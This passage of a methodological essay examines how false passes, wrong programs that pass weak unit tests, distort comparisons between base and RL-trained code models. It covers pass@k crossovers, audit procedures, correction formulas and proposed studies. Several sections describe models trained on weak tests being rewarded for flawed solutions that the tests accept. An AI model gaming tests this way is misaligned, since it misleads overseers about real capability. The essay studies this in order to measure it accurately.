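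On 880 LiveCodeBench problems, the Code-R1 model scored 28.1% at k = 1 and its starting model scored 23.8%. By k = 128, the starting model had overtaken it, with about 50% against 42.8%, and the starting model's score was still rising steeply while the Code-R1 model's was leveling off. A later version of the paper uses a newer set of 279 problems.

The difference in variety is clear in their data, at least for mathematics. Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's next word is. Entropy was about 0.47 for a base model and 0.22 for its RLVR-trained version on a set of contest problems, with both models at a temperature of 0.6.

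### Could false passes explain the crossover?

Yue and colleagues considered whether the base model succeeds at large k by luck. For mathematics, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. For code, they relied on the tests. They argue that passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible, so pass@k is a reliable measure for code.

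Random code won't pass, but a false pass is usually a serious attempt that gets some cases wrong, like the sorting program for the second-largest value. Such programs pass far more often than guesses would. Ma and colleagues found that LiveCodeBench's tests missed 21% of wrong human submissions, and that 40% of passing solutions to hard problems were wrong. Hard problems matter most at large k because the extra successes come from them.

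Very few false passes could produce the crossover on LiveCodeBench. Suppose that at k = 128 both models truly solve 42.8% of the problems, and that only the starting model produces false passes. To reach 50%, the starting model needs at least one false pass on about an eighth of the remaining problems. If the chance of a false pass is the same on each of those problems, a rate of about one in 950 programs is enough. At k = 1, this rate would add less than 0.1 points to the score, so an audit of one program per problem would almost certainly miss the false passes.

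This calculation shows only that false passes could explain the crossover. It assumes the trained model has no false passes, but that model leaves more problems unsolved than the base model and so has more opportunities for them. A small model's programs for problems beyond its ability may also be easier for the tests to reject than the human submissions behind the 21% figure.

The results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are better evidence for Yue and colleagues. The starting model still overtook the trained one on these extended suites at large k, so gaps in the original tests can't fully explain this result. But the extended suites have gaps too, and a chance of one in 950 is small enough to remain even after the tests improve considerably. A small lead on HumanEval+ may also depend on just a few of its 164 tasks.

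Part of the LiveCodeBench result would be easy to check, because Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50. The starting model solved 23 and the Code-R1 model solved 20, including 19 that both solved. If three of the four problems that only the starting model solved were false passes, the two models would have solved the same number.

### Requiring valid reasoning as well

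*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that luck does explain the crossover in mathematics. Many of the paper's problems come from AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer.

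They therefore propose *CoT-Pass@K*, named after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before its answer. It uses the standard estimator, but c counts only the attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a language model with 8 billion parameters checked each one three times. They report results under three rules, which require the reasoning to pass at least one, most or all of the checks.

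They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a true base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a fifth, which has many physics problems.

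The result depends on the checking model, which could accept flawed reasoning more often when it is in one model's style than in the other's. It also fits poorly with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues. On the AIME 2024 problems that their smaller base model rarely solved, they found valid reasoning from that model for 5 of the 6 they could judge, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model. Those are very few problems, and neither team checked the other's models.

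Training didn't eliminate flawed reasoning either. When Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. But on the median question, the checker found faults in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Nearly every flawed attempt on such a question earned the reward, much as the filter theory predicts for wrong programs late in training.

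CoT-Pass@K has so far been used only for mathematics. The 2026 version of the paper adds code, which the 2025 version did not cover, but scores it with ordinary pass@k on the grounds that running a program makes guessing much less likely. Both sides of the dispute therefore assume that guesses rarely pass unit tests. Since a correct program needs no explanation, the equivalent of checking the reasoning would be to run an extended test suite on all the sampled programs.

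The coding results in the 2026 version conflict with the earlier ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, whose developers selected strong tests for its training, with the distilled model it started from. The trained model stayed ahead on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with k up to 1,024. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept its lead on the newest version of the benchmark, where the models differed at large k only on medium and hard problems. Base models therefore do not always have an advantage on code at large k, even when the tests let some incorrect programs pass.

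Where the curves cross, false passes can shift the crossing point. If the starting model's more varied programs inflate its score more at the published crossing, the trained model is actually still ahead there, and the true crossing comes at a larger k or never. If the trained model's score is inflated more, the starting model has already overtaken it at a smaller k.

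## How to compare pass rates across training regimes

A fair comparison requires estimating φ, the share of passing programs that are wrong, separately for each model. A stronger test suite is not enough for this, because stronger suites also have gaps and faults, which may affect one model more than the other.

### Scoring the programs

The tasks should be new to both models. A test-optimized model has already been rewarded for whatever the tests on its training tasks accept, so its score on those tasks partly measures how well it fits the tests. A supervised model may have been trained on solutions to the same tasks.

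The next step is to save every program and run a second, stronger test suite on them. Reusing the saved programs ensures that any change in a model's score comes from the tests, not from chance differences between samples. A program should count as correct only if it passes both suites, because the second often doesn't include all the tests in the first. Zhang found that on 71 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, the original tests and the extra tests in HumanEval+ have no test in common.

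Neither model should have trained on the second suite or on tests from the same generator, because a model rewarded by such tests may keep mistakes that the second suite also misses. Zhang's held-out scores may have this weakness, because EvalPlus supplied both the rewards for the stronger-test arm and the tests for the final scores. That would favor the stronger-test arm, so its lead of 0.20 points may be slightly too large.

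### Auditing the passes

The second suite will still accept some wrong programs. Checking a random sample of each model's remaining passes individually gives an estimate of how many.

Rajan shows how to do this cheaply for bug fixes. A language model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report covers. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to remove inputs whose results vary by chance, and then on the fix under audit. Reviewers only have to read the fixes that behave differently from the reference. Checking 873 fixes cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents each, excluding the cost of review.

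Both models need to be audited under the same rules, because published audits get very different results. *TestJack* refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that shares its name with the agent mentioned earlier. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches on a later version of that benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). In that audit, 542 patches gave a different answer from the reference on a stated requirement. Two language models working separately both marked 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review then confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. The two audits covered different attempts, so the rules explain only part of the gap. Even so, if one model's φ came from *TestJack* and the other's from Rajan, the difference would mostly reflect the audits rather than the models.

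Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a program, and at least two should judge each case independently. In Rajan's training-data audit, two language models reviewed the same 169 suspicious fixes and agreed on 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.58.

A language model may also be worse at auditing programs from strong models than from weak ones. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked two advanced models to separate false passes from correct programs by reading the code. The measure was AUC, the chance that the judge rates a random correct program above a random false pass, so guessing gives 0.5. On programs from the small DeepSeek and Llama models in the training experiment, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another advanced model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own and each other's programs, all four scores were between 0.59 and 0.64. The judges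 did about as badly on each other's programs as on their own, so the programs themselves are probably harder to judge. This evidence comes from only a few judges and one benchmark.

Such a difference could cancel the whole correction to the gap. In the earlier example, the base model had a pass rate of 46% and a φ of 13.0%, the test-optimized model had a pass rate of 79% and a φ of 11.4%, and the true gap was 30 points. If the auditor finds 90% of the base model's false passes but only 60% of the test-optimized model's, the corrected rates are 40.6% and 73.6%. The gap is then 33 points, the same as under the weak tests.

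### Correcting each score

If correct programs always pass, the true rate is

q = p(1 − φ)

This gives 0.46 × 0.870 = 0.40 for the base model and 0.79 × 0.886 = 0.70 for the test-optimized model, a gap of 30 points. Applying the base model's φ to both would give a gap of 28.7 points, which is nearly right only because the two values of φ are close.

When they aren't close, a shared correction can be worse than no correction. In the earlier version of the example where f stayed at 10%, the test-optimized model passed 73% of the time and its φ was only 4.1%.

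| | Base model | Test-optimized model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 46% | 73% | 27 points |
| Corrected with 13.0% for both | 40% | 63.5% | 23.5 points |
| Corrected with each model's own φ | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

The uncorrected gap was 3 points too small, and the shared correction makes it 6.5 points too small.

Where tests reject some correct programs, one also has to audit a sample of the failures. If m is the share of failing programs that are correct, then

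q = p(1 − φ) + m(1 − p)

The share of failing programs that are correct usually differs between models, even if the tests reject correct programs from both at the same rate. In the earlier example, where the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 5% of correct ones, 3.6% of the base model's failures are correct, compared with 11.5% of the test-optimized model's. Without the second term, the formula gives 38% and 66.5% instead of 40% and 70%.

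These formulas apply to single attempts, not to pass@k, where one pass in hundreds of attempts can make a task count as solved. For pass@k, the auditor has to look for at least one correct program on each task counted as solved, starting with the tasks that have very few passes.

### How many passes to audit

The number depends on the difference one wants to detect. For two independent samples of equal size, a standard approximation is

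n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [φ₁(1 − φ₁) + φ₂(1 − φ₂)] / (φ₁ − φ₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| φ of one model | φ of the other | Passes to audit per model |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 4.1% | about 150 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |
| 13.0% | 11.4% | about 6,560 |

It isn't always necessary to establish that φ differs. If the question is how far apart the true rates are, what matters is the uncertainty of the corrected gap. The audit contributes a 95% margin of about

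1.96 × √[(p₁²φ₁(1 − φ₁) + p₂²φ₂(1 − φ₂)) / n]

With 200 audited passes per model, the gap in the first example would be 30 points, give or take 4.1. That sample is easily large enough to show that the test-optimized model is better, but too small to distinguish a true gap of 30 points from one of 33. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,340 audited passes per model.

Running a stronger suite first makes the audit more efficient. If it removed 80% of both models' false passes, φ would fall to about 3% for each, and 200 audits per model would give a margin of 1.8 points.

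These numbers assume that the passes are independent, but passes on the same task usually aren't. If the audit takes s passes from each task and their errors have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (s − 1)r. With ten passes per task and a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises from 1,060 to about 3,900. In Zhang's audit of 2,821 apparent false passes, the 95% interval for the share that were truly wrong was about as wide as it would be for 66 independent programs. Resampling whole tasks, with both models' programs for each task kept together, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

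HumanEval is therefore too small for this purpose. Even if two models passed all 164 tasks, an audit of one program per task could reliably distinguish a φ of 5% only from one of about 14% or more. More samples per task would help, but they can't make up for having too few tasks.

Small audits can still put a useful limit on φ. Experts checked 100 random passing repairs for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* and found no errors, so φ for the models as a group was probably below about 3%. This result does little to limit φ for any one model. The benchmark's separate check on LeetCode covered only 24 repairs per model, and a model with no rejections among 24 could have a φ of nearly 12%.

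### Checking the new tests

A language model can write the stronger suite, but many of its tests may be wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result when run on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Of six faulty tests examined more closely, one tried to import code from the wrong place, and another checked that a function for encoding HTML characters decoded them.

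Rajan then discarded tests that failed on the reference fix and used a model to judge whether each remaining test would reject the wrong patch it targeted. Over three runs, 42 of the model's positive verdicts could be checked by running the tests, and 16 of them (38%) were wrong. In all 16, the test accepted both the wrong patch and the reference fix. In a run without the reference-fix filter, the model judged 7 of 8 tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

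These samples are small and come from an outdated model, but they support the rule that a new test should count only if, when run, it passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong program it targets. Rajan later applied this rule to 324 wrong fixes from a coding agent's training data and got a working test for 290 of them.

A test can meet both conditions and still be unfair if it enforces choices in the reference solution that the task description leaves open. In *TestJack*, a second language model therefore checks each test against the description, without using the reference to decide what the task requires. If the description only implies a requirement and more than half of the models usually skip it, *TestJack* attributes the failures to the description rather than the programs. This rule works poorly with only two models, because it excuses a mistake only when both make it.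 Someone comparing two training methods should use a wider group of models, or human readers, to decide what is ambiguous.

Another way to check new tests is to run them on programs known to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to contest problems and ran them on human submissions already verified as correct or incorrect. They kept a generated test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. A new failure could still mean a bad test, a mislabeled submission or an unsuitable problem, and they kept 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

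A checker tested only on incorrect examples can look strict when it is broken. In one trial in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but it hadn't been able to read any of them. The trial included no good inputs, which would have exposed the problem.

### Drawing tests from both models

Tests aimed at one model's mistakes can distort a comparison even if every test is valid. Suppose new tests catch 80% of the targeted model's false passes and 40% of the other model's. In the example with pass rates of 46% and 79%, the base model has 6 false passes per 100 programs and the test-optimized model has 9.

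| New tests target | Base model | Test-optimized model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (original tests only) | 46% | 79% | 33 points |
| The base model | 41.2% | 75.4% | 34.2 points |
| The test-optimized model | 43.6% | 71.8% | 28.2 points |
| Both equally | 41.2% | 71.8% | 30.6 points |

The true gap is 30 points, so tests aimed at the base model make the comparison worse than no new tests at all.

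Something similar happens on language tasks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the questions that one model found easy and tested 18 models on the rest. On a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80% to 90%, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and models did especially badly if they were built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. A search for tests that defeat one coding model could likewise favor tests that penalize that model's interpretation of vague descriptions.

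Writing the tests without looking at any programs would avoid this bias, but it misses most errors. *TestJack* audited each passing attempt to find the wrong ones. SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens each task's tests in advance, caught only 9.9% of those wrong attempts. Tests written from a few random attempts and then run on all the others caught 72.4%, at about 15% of the cost of the full audit.

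To compare two models, one can sample the same number of passing programs from each, hide which model wrote them, and write tests that expose any faults. Every test that passes the checks then runs on all the programs from both models. The final scores should exclude the programs used to write the tests, since a program is certain to fail a test written to expose its fault.

If a base model makes a wide variety of mistakes and a test-optimized model repeats a few, taking the same number of samples from each will reveal a larger share of the test-optimized model's mistakes. The shared tests can also reject correct programs. In *TestJack*, they rejected 1,863 attempts, but the individual audits agreed with only 49.2% of those rejections. *TestJack* attributes the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. For both reasons, the random audit of each model's passes and failures is still necessary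 after the new tests have run.

### Which conclusions survive without a correction

If the tests accept every correct program, the pass rate is an upper limit on the true rate, so when the score is low, we can conclude without an audit that the model solves few tasks.

A lead survives if it is larger than any plausible difference in inflation. The worst case for the leading model is that its rival has no false passes at all. Even then, the leader is truly better as long as

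φ₂ < 1 − p₁ / p₂

where model 2 is the leader. For pass rates of 46% and 79%, the limit is 41.8%. It is higher than almost every estimate of φ in the studies described so far, so the lead is safe unless the tests are exceptionally weak. If 5% of the trailing model's failures could be correct programs, one replaces p₁ with p₁ + 0.05(1 − p₁), and the limit falls to 38.4%.

Small gains are much less secure. For the coding agents whose pass rate rose from 35.2% to 39.6% with reinforcement learning, the limit is 11.1%. *TestJack* refuted 7.6% of another model's passes on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the agents' tasks came from. If the same φ applied to the trained agent, its lead would shrink to 1.4 points in the worst case.

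One can also set a plausible range for φ and calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps. If φ is between 5% and 20% for each model and the tests accept all correct programs, the true gap behind the 33-point lead is between 19.5 and 38.3 points. For the coding agents, it is between −1.8 and +9.5 points, so one can't conclude from the scores alone that training helped. Chance variation in the pass rates would widen both ranges.

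### A study that would isolate the training method

A direct test would train copies of one checkpoint, preferably a model trained only to predict text, in different ways. One group would imitate example solutions, another would get reinforcement learning on weak tests, and a third would get it on strong tests. The example solutions shouldn't be selected using the weak tests, or the first group would also learn from incorrect programs that pass them. A useful fourth group would imitate the starting model's own programs that passed the weak tests. Comparing this group with the one that got reinforcement learning on the same tests would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of selecting programs by their test results.

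All groups should use the same tasks and the same total compute, including the compute used to generate programs during reinforcement learning. The groups will probably still differ in ability, which affects every measure of false passes, so the researchers should save checkpoints throughout training and also compare models with equal true rates q. If the group trained on weak tests has a higher f at the same q, greater ability can't be the reason.

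Zhang's experiment is the closest precedent for such a study, but it lacked a supervised group and didn't report false passes on held-out tasks. A new study should keep every program written for the held-out tasks and every final model so others can audit them. It should also use two sets of held-out tests, one with the same kinds of gaps as the weak training tests and one with different gaps, because false passes learned in training should occur mostly on the first set.

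To detect a difference in φ as small as 5% versus 8%, the study would need more than 1,000 held-out tasks that the models can often pass. It would also need several training runs per group, because two runs with the same settings can produce different results. The exact test that Zhang used to compare paired runs needs at least five pairs to reach the 5% level, and the lowest p-value five pairs can give is 0.031.

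The auditors would receive programs from all groups in random order, with no sign of which training produced them. Before seeing any results, the researchers should fix the audit rules and the smallest difference that matters, and they should make sure that their quality checks are workable. Zhang's second blind check of sample labels failed, which could have been predicted from the numbers in the plan. Zhang then adopted a rule that such a check may go ahead only if a calculation shows at least an 80% chance of passing when the labels are sound.
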